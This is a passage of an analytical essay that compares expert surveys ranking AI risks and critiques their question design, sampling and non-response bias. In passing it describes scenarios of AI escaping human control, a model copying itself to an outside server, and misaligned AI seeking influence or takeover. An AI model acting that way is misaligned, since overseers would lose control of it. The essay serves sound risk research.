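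The survey also has a category called "Cybersecurity for AI models", which is mostly about protecting AI systems from thieves and intruders, not about AI attacking other computers. High scores in it are therefore evidence of concern about stolen models, but little evidence of concern about cyber misuse. One area in the category, access control, scored 4.75 for importance, above cyber evaluations, but only 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger, longer programmes for security problems like this.

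Autonomy is even harder to find, because the survey spread it over many areas. Besides the four in the table, six areas covered interactions between several AI agents, and all six ranked in the top 18. The deception item also includes persuasion, which a human propagandist could exploit as easily as a misaligned model could. An "autonomous systems" score built from these areas would depend on which ones were included.

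The respondents may also have favoured their own fields. The team recruited people who had published in an area and encouraged them to rate the areas they knew. This is the best way to find people who understand a topic such as the monitoring of agents, but those people may also hope to receive the $10 million. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and say they could not check for it because the answers were anonymous. When IAPS introduced its *Expert Survey* on its website, it called the result a ranking of the research areas' "potential impact", which a hurried reader could take to mean the impact of the risks.

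The list included evaluations of automated AI research, which test whether a model can improve AI systems by itself, but too few people rated this area for it to be ranked.

### Interviews about AI that does AI research

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025 and lasting 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits.

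The worry is that AI systems able to do the work of AI researchers could help build better AI systems, which could do that work better still. An "intelligence explosion" is the extreme case, in which the process speeds up until it no longer needs people. Field and colleagues defined automated AI research much more loosely, to cover any AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most advanced models, including systems that work under close human direction.

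Twenty of the 25 called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. That is 80%, compared with 26.8% for the leading risk in the Delphi study's top-three question, but the two percentages come from very different questions.

Field and colleagues' interviewer first asked participants how AI would speed up AI research, whether this would feed back on itself, whether they expected an intelligence explosion, and what companies would do with such systems. The interviewer asked about risks from automated research only in the tenth of 14 core questions. In the eleventh, the interviewer asked how worried participants were about these risks "compared to other AI risks", without listing the others. Participants did not have to say whether they feared automated research more than engineered viruses. They could call it "one of the most" severe risks without ranking it above any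 particular risk, because they could have said the same of five others.

Recruitment also favoured people who took the subject seriously. The team invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to take part. Seven of them were found by searching for papers that used phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion". Eight came from conference workshops, including one on models that improve themselves without human supervision. The other ten came through professional contacts and suggestions from earlier participants. Field and colleagues looked for dissent by including papers that criticised the idea and asking participants to suggest people who might disagree with them. But researchers who dismiss the subject are unlikely to have written a paper on it or to spend an hour discussing it.

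Sorting the answers also took some judgement. Field alone identified the themes, and the team used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort participants' positions for the paper's charts, including the one showing how high a priority they gave this risk. Nobody independently repeated the thematic coding to check the results.

The interviews are better evidence of why researchers worry than of how many do. In 18 interviews, participants described automated research as a "meta risk" that makes other AI risks worse. One called it "a superset worry", since a system that improves itself gets better at everything. Another said it "just speeds up other threat models". In 17 interviews, participants feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. Power concentration came up in only six, although the paper's abstract lists it among the concerns participants raised most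 often.

The "meta risk" argument is a good reason to pay attention to automated research, but it also makes the subject hard to rank. Suppose automated AI researchers produce a much better biology model, and a terrorist uses it to design a virus. The deaths would belong under both CBRN and automated research, which made the model possible. Ranking the two against each other is a bit like asking whether smoking or lung cancer kills more people. Automated research would come first on any list that counted all the harm it might contribute to, but could score close to zero if the list counted only harm that fits no other category.

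It doesn't always fit under autonomous systems either. It does if the systems escape human direction, but some participants worried about a company or government that keeps full control of its AI researchers and uses them to leave everyone else behind. That scenario is closer to the human takeover that worried the Summit attendees.

In 16 interviews, participants doubted explosive growth on technical grounds, such as limits on computing power or data. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself at all. So the 20 who called automated research a severe and urgent risk must include some who thought explosive growth unlikely.

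### How the field saw it in 2020

An older study, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021), dealt with likelihood more directly. The survey went to 135 researchers in August 2020, most of them at leading organisations in AI safety and governance. Seventy-five replied, a response rate of 56%, which was much higher than for the IAPS survey or the interviews.

The survey asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability that each of five scenarios was the cause. Two of the scenarios came from *What failure looks like*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

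| Scenario | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and people go extinct or lose all control |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some control |
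| War | Developments in AI lead to or worsen a war between humans, who use AI-enabled, nuclear or other weapons |
| Misuse | One or more people or groups deliberately misuse AI, outside such a war |

A sixth option covered everything else.

The median probabilities for the five scenarios all fell between 10% and 12.5%, so none stood out, and "other" had the highest median, at 20%. The medians were close even though respondents did not all consider the scenarios equally likely. For every scenario, at least one person put the probability at 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios no more than 10% each. The middle half of answers for superintelligence ran from 5% to 20%. Respondents also had low confidence in their estimates, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

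On these figures, respondents rated misuse about as likely as any single way of losing control of AI. But the list had three scenarios about misaligned AI and only one about misuse. The median respondent's total for the three misaligned AI scenarios was 50%. That is more than the sum of the three medians, which can happen when respondents disagree about which scenario is most likely. For example, if one person answers 40%, 5% and 5%, a second 5%, 40% and 5%, and a third 5%, 5% and 40%, the median for each scenario is 5%, but everyone's total is 50%. Many respondents may have agreed that misaligned AI was a leading danger while disagreeing about how it would happen. Whether misuse roughly tied with loss of control or came well behind it depends on whether the three scenarios are counted separately or together.

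The misuse scenario also can't serve as a proxy for cyber or CBRN threats, because it could cover a dictator with perfect surveillance as well as a terrorist with an engineered disease. Nuclear weapons appeared by name in the war scenario. Cyberattacks had no scenario of their own, perhaps because few people think a cyberattack alone could end humanity or permanently ruin its future.

The percentages also depend on the question's assumption that a catastrophe had happened. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, drew on a fuller, unpublished paper about the survey and reported that respondents put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at a median of about 10%. If misuse accounts for about a tenth of that, the chance of a catastrophe from misuse is roughly 1%. This is only a rough guide, since multiplying two medians does not give the median respondent's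 view. The post also reported a modest tendency for people in government and policy to give more weight to war and misuse, and for technical people to give more to misaligned AI.

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* used a very broad definition of catastrophe, which included any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the survey pointed out that this covers a nuclear war in 2050 that a safe AI system could have prevented, had anyone built one. The survey's authors replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear. They also accepted that the scenarios were not fully separate, and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

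Another reader tried to use the probabilities to set priorities, by matching each scenario to a field of research and comparing the totals. Clarke advised against this because respondents were very unsure, the scenarios overlapped, and one kind of work can reduce several risks at once. Better cooperation between countries, for instance, might make both war and misaligned AI less likely.

Comparing this survey with the Summit's doesn't show that AI safety professionals have grown less worried about losing control of AI, because the two surveys asked different questions. Respondents in 2020 judged what would cause a catastrophe, and the median respondent gave misaligned AI half the probability. Attendees in 2026 said where they would send extra resources, and they wanted slightly less work on misaligned AI. The same person could easily hold both views. There was some movement even before 2020,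 since 69% of that survey's respondents had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field.

### The only direct comparison

Of these four studies, only O'Brien and colleagues' scored CBRN, cyber and autonomous behaviour separately on the same questions. The score for each line of research was how much it would reduce severe harm, multiplied by how far $10 million would advance it in two years. CBRN evaluations scored highest, deception evaluations were 0.03 points behind, and cyber evaluations were about a point lower.

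The questionnaire put these three areas in the same category, so mostly the same people probably rated all three. This is an advantage over the Delphi study, where partly different groups rated each risk, but the group had only three or four people. The category also included evaluations of automated AI research. Even among people who had chosen to answer questions about dangerous capabilities, no more than two gave a full rating to this risk, which 20 of Field and colleagues' 25 participants put among the most severe and urgent.

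## Do national security practitioners and AI researchers give the same answers?

The studies discussed so far mostly surveyed people who work on AI safety or build advanced AI. Two other surveys covered broader groups, one American national security practitioners and the other AI researchers of every kind. Their best-known results look very different. In the first, 72% of practitioners put hostile misuse of AI among their top three threats, and their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. In the second, only 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked what worried them most.

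### Who the practitioners are

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, ran the practitioner survey. Its partner and funder was the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 people, about a third of the 350 invited. The team found them through professional contacts and referrals from earlier respondents, and offered each $150 for a questionnaire that took 30 to 50 minutes. Most answered online between 30 April and 15 July 2026, and 16 answered in an interview.

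All 111 respondents were based in the United States, and 87% were serving or had served in its government. Those with government service typically had ten years' experience. Respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals, who seldom answer questionnaires about AI.

However, "national security practitioner" is a broad label. Respondents could name more than one main area of expertise, and 55% named technology or technology policy, while 16% named cybersecurity and 15% named CBRN. About 85% worked on the risks and opportunities of AI in their jobs, so many of them could also have answered a survey of AI safety professionals.

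### What they ranked first

Respondents ranked the top three threats from AI to US national security, choosing from a list. The four leading answers were:

| Threat | Share ranking it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons | 72% |
| Automated disinformation and narrative manipulation | 51% |
| Cybersecurity vulnerabilities in AI systems | 39% |
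| Humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems | 39% |

The first option combines cyber misuse with CBRN, as the Delphi study's "weapons and cyberattacks" did, so the 72% can't be divided between them. The third option doesn't help separate them, because it covers weaknesses in AI systems themselves, not AI attacks on other computers.

The fourth option comes closest to loss of control, but it describes only a gradual loss. "Ceding agency" suggests people handing over decisions bit by bit, until they no longer have the skill or knowledge to take them back. One respondent worried about "not fully understanding what all has been outsourced to AI". Control could also be lost suddenly, for example if a model copied itself to an outside server. Respondents who feared this may not have recognised their concern in an option that includes the word "gradually", so the 39% may undercount concern about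 loss of control.

A later question suggests that the way a list describes the danger affects the ranking. When the same people ranked the risks of bringing AI into the armed forces, their top concern was that AI would speed up military decisions until human commanders could not keep up, which 62% put in their top three. Lethal weapons that act without human authorisation came second on average ranking, and an adversary using AI to erode America's technological lead came third. Loss of human control therefore ranked above the threat from a rival in this list, although it ranked well below hostile misuse in the other. Both answers are reasonable, because the dangers in a military command post differ from those facing the whole country.

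### A one-in-three chance of what?

The practitioners also estimated the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median was 33%, and 87% of respondents said at least 10%. But the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and the answers clustered towards the two ends, so few respondents gave an estimate near the median.

The median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, so at least half of those who answered put it at 33% or lower. That does not support Tkeshelashvili's description of respondents as "very confident" that this will happen, which she gave at the survey's launch event, according to Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*.

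It is also unclear what they thought would happen. "Outside human control" could describe an agent that engineers shut down after an afternoon, or the permanent end of human authority. Only 26% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more to AI causing a catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of AI-driven extinction within fifty years below 1%. Since 2050 is well beyond the ten-year limit, anyone who expected a loss of control to kill that many people should have given the catastrophe at least as high a probability as loss of control. Many respondents must therefore have imagined a loss of control that kills far fewer people, unless their answers were inconsistent. The answer formats may explain some of the difference, because respondents typed in a number for loss of control but chose from ranges for the catastrophe.

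If so, respondents could consistently rank hostile misuse first and give loss of control a one-in-three chance, because a fairly likely event that does limited damage need not be the top threat. The survey had no question about the probability of a major attack using AI, so its results don't show whether these respondents considered loss of control more or less likely than misuse.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept for the benefits of AI leadership, and compared each answer with the same person's estimate of the actual risk. In the report's foreword, IST's chief executive and a retired general wrote that "a majority of respondents" put the risk at or above their own limit. But the comparison covers only the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions. Nearly a quarter of those asked for a limit said they were too uncertain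 to give one. Of the 56, 45% put the risk above their limit and another 16% put it in the same range. That is a striking share of the 56, but it is only about 34 people, or 31% of everyone who took the survey.

### What the cyber and weapons specialists added

After the general questions, respondents with relevant expertise could answer sections on cybersecurity, nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological weapons. These sections separate dangers that the top-three question had merged, but far fewer people answered them.

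Forty-two people answered the cybersecurity section. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe them as "mostly cybersecurity experts", which is hard to reconcile with their report that 16% of participants, or about 18 people, named cybersecurity as a main area. When the 42 rated different kinds of attack, 52% called the use of AI to find and exploit software flaws a critical risk, and 90% called it critical or high. Social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up passwords or money, came next at 35% critical. Only 23% rated entirely new attack techniques as critical. The written comments explain why new techniques worried them less. One respondent didn't expect AI to "break security" but thought it would be very efficient at finding the gaps that most organisations already have. Others pointed to small water and power utilities, which can't afford good defences.

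Among these respondents, 88% expected AI to bring significant or transformational gains in cyber defence, but 57% thought it would shift the balance towards attackers, at least at first. In the full sample, 78% chose cybersecurity and defence as an area where AI could help national security most, making it the most popular answer. A respondent could therefore see cyber as both the main benefit of AI and one of its main risks.

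One question in the cyber section was about losing control of an autonomous system, so not all of the section's results are evidence about cyber misuse. No respondents were highly confident that operators could rein in an AI system once it went beyond its assigned task in cyberspace. The largest group, 48%, answered that it "depends entirely on implementation", while 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible.

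Only 25 people, mostly CBRN experts, answered the section on chemical and biological weapons, so each person's answer moves a result by about four percentage points. In biology, 64% were very or extremely concerned that AI would worsen dual-use problems, compared with 41% in chemistry. A third thought AI already meaningfully increased the danger of biological weapons development, and another 37% expected it to within two or three years.

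At the launch, Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said that 70% thought the danger had already risen and that 33% expected it to rise within two to three years, but the 70% is the total of both groups. According to Mauro, she also said that this was more agreement than she usually heard from people who build biological AI models or have worked in a laboratory. That is only her impression, but the survey's written answers show what such people might dispute. Most respondents accepted that AI can already design pathogens, but several objected that design is the easy part and that an attacker would still have to grow, store and spread the pathogen. Respondents also disagreed about whether small groups or governments were more likely to attack.

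The 42 people who answered the nuclear section had different concerns again. Faulty or ambiguous AI recommendations and "automation bias", meaning too much trust in a machine's advice when time is short, were each among the top three risks for 62% of them. They feared that a false warning would lead a government to launch by accident. Surveys put nuclear weapons under CBRN, alongside terrorists making nerve agents, but these specialists mainly worried about officials relying on AI that makes mistakes. That can happen without a hostile user or an AI with goals of its own, so it has no obvious place in a three-way ranking of autonomous systems, cyber misuse and CBRN, and "adversarial misuse" wouldn't cover it either.

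The specialist sections used different scales, but the cyber section and the chemical and biological section both included a question on whether AI favours attack or defence. Similar shares chose attack, 24 of 42 people in the cyber section and 13 of 25 in the other. Even a large gap would not have shown which danger was greater, because a slight advantage for someone making a contagious virus could lead to far more deaths than a large advantage for someone stealing passwords.

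### What researchers wrote in their own words

The survey of researchers came from University College London (UCL). For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers in four AI-related fields to a large online archive since 2020. They emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, offered no payment, and kept the survey open from 20 June to 22 July 2024.

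The paper's 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the survey. The analysis covers only the 4,260 people who finished it and gave consent, or 4.3% of those invited. They came from 92 countries, with 25% from the United States, and 77% worked at universities or research organisations. Many were not specialists in the most advanced models. The sample included scientists who apply AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study AI, although three-quarters of respondents said their job mostly involved AI.

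The best-known result comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, but found it unhelpful and sorted the answers by hand. One researcher read a tenth of them and drew up 65 categories. The team discussed these, reduced them to 51, and then categorized all the answers. Each answer could go in up to three categories, so the percentages add up to about 137%. The paper doesn't report any check of whether two people categorizing the answers separately would have made the same choices.

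These are the four most common codes, followed by the ones closest to autonomous-systems risk and cyber misuse.

| Code | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Intentional harm by members of the public or criminals |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | AI spreading false or misleading content |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing human labour |
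| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
| Security | 1.2% | AI creating or exposing security risks |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |

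The survey has no specific code for biological weapons or cyberattacks. A response about terrorists designing a virus would probably have been coded as malicious use, along with a response about greedy companies. Malicious use is also hard to distinguish from misuse. The paper's example of misuse is a comment that AI could be "misused in the wrong hands", which sounds a lot like malice. The survey therefore can't rank cyber misuse against CBRN any better than IST's top-three question can.

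The 3.4% of answers coded as existential risk understates concern about losing control, because the team split that concern among several codes. Its example for existential risk is "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction", but it put a worry about high-stakes decisions by AI that may not share human interests under alignment and control. These two codes and disempowerment together account for between 4.0% and 8.4% of answers, depending on how many answers received more than one of the three. Adding the codes for advanced AI and safety would raise the upper limit to 12%, though some of those answers may have been about something else.

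Harmful use is still well ahead when its categories are regrouped in the same way. O'Donovan and colleagues found that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. So researchers in 2024 were a good deal more likely to name harm from how people use AI than harm from AI acting on its own, regardless of where the team drew the line between existential risk and alignment.

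### Why 3% doesn't mean that 97% disagree

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a "corrective" to the focus on long-term, speculative dangers in AI safety. Members of the team went further in the title of a Responsible AI UK article, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. But the survey asked respondents for only one thing, so someone who worried most about disinformation, and almost as much about extinction, would usually have written only about disinformation.

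The same reasoning would give absurd results for the rest of the table. Nearly 90% of the answers did not mention malicious use and more than 95% did not mention bias, but this does not show that researchers think criminals won't use AI or that its decisions are always fair. The answers were spread so widely that even the most common worry was the first choice of only a small minority.

A single open answer can leave out much of what a respondent worries about. The survey also let respondents tick harms on a list taken from a British survey of the public, and cybercrime was among the three they ticked most, with disinformation and the use of people's data without consent. Yet cybercrime barely showed up in the open answers, only 1.2% of which came under security and 0.9% under fraud. Some people who worried about cybercrime may have written about "bad actors" and been counted under malicious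 use. Others presumably thought it a real harm but not the worst one.

If most researchers had expected AI to wipe out humanity, far more than 3% would surely have mentioned it when asked for their greatest worry. In the same survey, 87% said that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% said that the risks were greater. These results suggest that AI researchers as a group aren't preoccupied with extinction, but they don't show how many researchers consider it a serious possibility or what probability they would give it.

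O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately did not ask researchers how likely they think human extinction is. The 2023 AI Impacts survey did ask for the probability of extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, and the team criticises it for treating researchers as people with special knowledge of the future. That criticism has some merit, since expertise in computer vision does not include training in forecasting. But without asking the question, the team can't use its results to show that researchers think extinction is unlikely. The Responsible AI UK article itself presents the answers as useful for understanding current perceptions of risk, not for prediction.

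### Where the two groups agree

People using AI to cause harm ranked first in both surveys. Automated disinformation ranked second among the practitioners, and misinformation ranked third among the researchers' written worries. Disinformation was also one of the three harms that researchers ticked most often. The Delphi panel's top concerns were similar, with weapons and cyberattacks first and disinformation third. These studies asked different people different questions in different years, so their agreement is less likely to be an accident of one survey's design. But they agree on a very broad category. A practitioner who chose "adversarial misuse" may have been thinking of the Chinese army, while a researcher who wrote about "bad actors" may have been thinking of a teenager making fake videos.

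Both groups also leaned slightly towards caution about the pace of AI development. Among practitioners, 38% wanted a balance between safety and speed, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. In the UCL survey, four in ten researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed (Tech Brew, 2025). Neither result shows which dangers made respondents cautious.

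The practitioners expect human-level AI at about the same time as the leaders of the AI safety field do. Their median best guess was 2032, compared with 2033 for the Summit attendees, although the two surveys defined human-level AI differently. The UCL team asked researchers only whether artificial general intelligence was inevitable, without defining it or specifying a date. About half said it was and a quarter said it wasn't.

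### Why profession can't explain the rest

The surveys differed in almost every way, not only in who answered them, so their results can't show that security officials fear rogue AI while AI researchers do not.

| | Practitioners | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Top three threats from AI to US national security | The one thing about AI that most worries you |
| Answers | Ranked choices from a list | Respondents' own words, coded afterwards |
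| Dates | April to July 2026 | June to July 2024 |
| Location | All in the United States | 92 countries, 25% in the United States |
| Share of invited people in the results | 32% | 4% |

IST's question was about national security, so practitioners who worried about mass unemployment had little reason to say so. Researchers were free to name it, and 7% did. If IST had put its question to the researchers, many would no doubt have chosen weapons too. The percentages also can't be compared directly. When everyone picks three items, the shares add up to 300%, so an option can reach 72% without being most people's first choice. In the UCL survey, respondents had to think of a worry unprompted, and it usually had to be their biggest one.

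The 33% for loss of control is even less comparable with the 3% for existential risk. The 33% is the median probability given to an event that need not kill anyone, while the 3% is the share of people who named existential risk as their greatest worry. A researcher could have given loss of control a 33% chance and still have named disinformation as their greatest worry.

AI also changed a lot in the two years between the surveys. IST opened its survey just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills, and closed it just before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, as Tkeshelashvili pointed out at the launch. The researchers answered in the summer of 2024, before both events. They might give different answers now, and practitioners might have given different answers in 2024.

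To isolate the effect of profession, a team would have to ask both groups the same questions at the same time and account for what respondents already believed about AI. In the UCL survey, where everyone answered the same question in the same month, about 5% of those who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Answers differed less between company and university researchers. Hype was named by 7% of company researchers and 4% of university researchers, and jobs by 9% and 7%. Among the practitioners, 80% expected human-level AI within a decade, and that belief may have shaped their answers as much as their years in government did.

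## How does the choice of respondents change the ranking?

A survey can miss someone's view because they never joined the field, were not invited, ignored the invitation, or skipped the question about a particular risk. Any of these omissions can leave a sample of people who are more worried about AI than the group they are supposed to represent.

A survey that over-represents worried people can still rank the risks correctly. If the people it missed would have scored every risk half a point lower, including them would not change the order. The order would change only if the difference were larger for some risks than for others.

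### Who joins the field, and who gets invited

People who think AI could escape human control are more likely to work on AI safety than people who dismiss the idea. Someone who worries about biased hiring software may do related research but call it AI ethics, and someone who worries about engineered viruses may join a biosecurity institute. A survey of AI safety professionals therefore includes many people who chose their career because they worried about loss of control. If respondents rate how large each danger is, loss of control is likely to rank high even if everyone in the field answers.

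O'Brien and colleagues mostly invited researchers who had published on the research areas in their survey, so the choice of topics largely determined who was invited. A danger that few researchers had written about would have had few advocates among those invited. The team first contacted 470 researchers, then another 45 when some categories attracted few answers.

The Delphi study was more open, since at least 109 of its 272 panellists (40%) came through its public form or professional networks. Those who filled in the form had in effect nominated themselves.

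A small survey from 2021 suggests how much respondents from one organisation can affect the results. It went to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. One question was how likely the future was to be drastically worse because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer was 30% overall. It was 70% among respondents from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers are unusually pessimistic about AI, and 26% among those who named another employer.

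The 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers found a median estimate of only 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI, even though its definition also covered misuse. Only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer in 2020 worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in 2021. This doesn't fully explain the gap between the surveys, since the 2021 figure for other employers, 26%, is still well above 10%. The questions also differed, and the person who ran the 2021 survey worked at MIRI, which may have affected who replied. But adding or removing a few MIRI staff would have changed the average. It would also have moved misaligned AI up or down a ranking, unless MIRI staff were just as pessimistic about the other risks.

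The field is small enough that the same people appear in more than one study. The panellists whom Saeri and colleagues list as co-authors include Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led the national security survey, and Chin and Raman, who have both written about how to categorise AI risks. A few shared names can't explain why different surveys rank weapons and cyberattacks near the top, but they are a reason not to treat each new survey as an independent set of opinions.

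### The dispute over the Summit survey

When the organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security published their survey, some readers objected that people who doubt existential risk would not have attended. One commenter pointed out that anyone who thinks advanced AI is very far away has less reason to become an AI safety leader, so the sample was probably skewed towards people who expect it soon as well as towards those who consider it dangerous. The same commenter added that people who worry about the harms of today's AI often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend.

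The organisers had already said much the same, warning that their respondents were a self-selected group who had mostly concluded that these risks deserve attention. The median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment therefore reflects the views of that group, not of AI experts in general. The objection matters less for the question about resources, because the organisers wanted to know how people who already work on existential risk would divide their effort.

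Another critic argued that the sample did not represent even the people who do worry, estimating that the circle the organisers invited accounts for about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The critic also complained of an echo chamber, because the organisers had recommended memos calling for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, polled the people who had received them, and presented the results as the view of the field's leaders. Human takeover came first in the survey, so this objection applies directly to the ranking.

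One of the organisers replied that some talks and popular memos had emphasised human takeover, and some attendees had answered after seeing them. But attendees soon determined by vote which memos were most prominent. They voted heavily for memos on the dangers of AI that does what its owners want, and gave less support to some that the organisers had picked. The organiser also thought many people had probably answered before reading any memos, but did not have the full data. The votes suggest that the interest in human takeover was genuine, though they can't show what people thought before they read the memos. If the survey software recorded when each person answered, the organisers could compare early answers with late ones.

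A third commenter was more concerned about blending. This commenter listed several schools of thought outside the circle that the critics had in mind:

- MIRI and people who share its views
- campaigners for a pause in AI development
- academic machine learning researchers
- people who study how many AI systems and institutions interact
- people around Anthropic, who tend to be more favourable to racing ahead

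The commenter argued that each school has only a few real thought leaders, and that any gathering as large as the Summit averages their views with those of many less influential people. The commenter thought a better test would be whether the organisers had invited each school's strongest critics of the consensus, and guessed that the Summit would do moderately well on this. An attendee said that about two and a half of the five schools were decently represented.

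The Summit's average of −0.14 for misaligned AI takeover combined the answers of two groups who leaned in opposite directions, depending on when they expected AGI. If all 59 respondents answered, five more people choosing "much more" would have made the score slightly positive. It would have taken 24 more people choosing "much less" to bring the score for human takeover below zero. A different guest list could therefore easily have reversed the finding on misaligned AI, but probably not the general support for more work on human takeover.

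### Who answers

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in their views from people who don't. For a simple average or percentage, its expected size is roughly:

bias = covariance of response probability and opinion ÷ mean response probability

Here, "opinion" is 1 for a person who ranks the risk first and 0 for anyone else, so its average is the share who rank it first. The covariance measures whether people who are more likely to answer are also more likely to rank the risk first. If the two are unrelated, the covariance is zero and even a very low response rate causes no bias.

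Suppose a team invites 2,000 people. Half are keen on surveys about AI risk and have a 30% chance of answering, while the rest are reluctant and have a 10% chance. These figures are invented, but the overall response rate of 20% matches that of the Delphi study's tracked invitations.

| | Keen half | Reluctant half | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Answered | 300 | 100 | 400 |
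| Rank risk A first, among those invited | 350 (35%) | 150 (15%) | 500 (25%) |
| Rank risk A first, among those who answered | 105 (35%) | 15 (15%) | 120 (30%) |
| Rank risk B first, among those invited | 200 (20%) | 360 (36%) | 560 (28%) |
| Rank risk B first, among those who answered | 60 (20%) | 36 (36%) | 96 (24%) |

The survey shows 30% for risk A, five percentage points above the true share of 25%. The formula gives the same bias. The average of response probability times opinion over everyone is 0.5 × 0.30 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.06. Subtracting the product of the two averages, 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, leaves a covariance of 0.01. Dividing that by the mean response probability of 0.20 gives a bias of 0.05.

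Five points is enough to reverse the order here. Risk B is actually ahead by 28% to 25%, but A leads in the survey by 30% to 24%. This happens even though nobody in the example lied or misunderstood the question, and the people who answered in each half were perfectly typical of that half.

Inviting more people doesn't fix this problem. If the team wrote to 20,000 people, it would get about 4,000 answers instead of 400, and risk A would still come out at 30%. The result would only look more trustworthy, because the 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance in who answers, would be narrower. With 100 answers, the interval would run from about 21% to 39% and include the true figure. With 4,000, it would run from about 29% to 31% and exclude it. University College London's survey of AI researchers had more than 4,000 respondents, but they were only about 4% of those invited, so its size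 doesn't protect it from this problem.

A higher response rate reduces the bias only if the rate rises proportionally more among reluctant people than among keen ones. Suppose reminders raise both rates by half, to 45% and 15%. The survey will still show 30%, because keen people are still three times as likely to answer. If the reminders instead add 20 percentage points to each original rate, the figure falls to 27.5%. To remove the bias entirely, the team would have to get the reluctant half to answer as often as the keen half.

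### What surveyors can do about it

One remedy is weighting, which means counting some answers more heavily to make up for missing ones. In the example, each keen respondent would stand for 3.3 people and each reluctant one for ten. The 105 and 15 people who ranked risk A first would then represent 350 and 150, which gives the correct 25%. But the team needs to know which half each person belongs to. It can look this up if the halves are company staff and university staff, but not if they are people who worry about AI and people who don't, because it can't tell how worried the people who ignored the invitation are.

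A more direct remedy is to follow up a random sample of non-respondents and try hard to get a reply, perhaps by offering money or asking just one question. In the example, 380 of the 1,600 non-respondents, or about 24%, would rank risk A first, and combining the non-respondents' answers with the respondents' recovers the true figure. But these people have already ignored at least one request, and if only the keener ones reply, some of the bias will remain.

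Several teams have used public records to compare respondents with non-respondents. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), a survey of machine learning researchers, the 406 respondents had been in the field for 8.6 years on average, compared with 11.1 years for a random sample of 399 non-respondents. They also had fewer citations, about 2,700 compared with 4,500. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), a survey of AI researchers about immigration, also found that respondents were less cited than a group of 446 non-respondents and more likely to work at universities, which the paper describes as a common skew in surveys of AI talent.

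People who answer such surveys tend to be less senior, and company employees may be underrepresented. But comparing respondents with the wider field on traits like these doesn't show what the people missing from the sample think about AI risk. A sample could match the field on age, employer and citations and still include too many people who are worried about it.

Researchers can also reduce the bias in advance. For the 2023 AI Impacts survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) kept the description in their invitations vague so that people's views would not affect whether they answered. In a trial, people offered $50 responded at a substantially higher rate than people offered nothing, so the team offered everyone the money. The final response rate was 15%. The team looked for response bias and found none large enough to change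 the results much, but could not rule out differences in opinion that they could not detect in the data.

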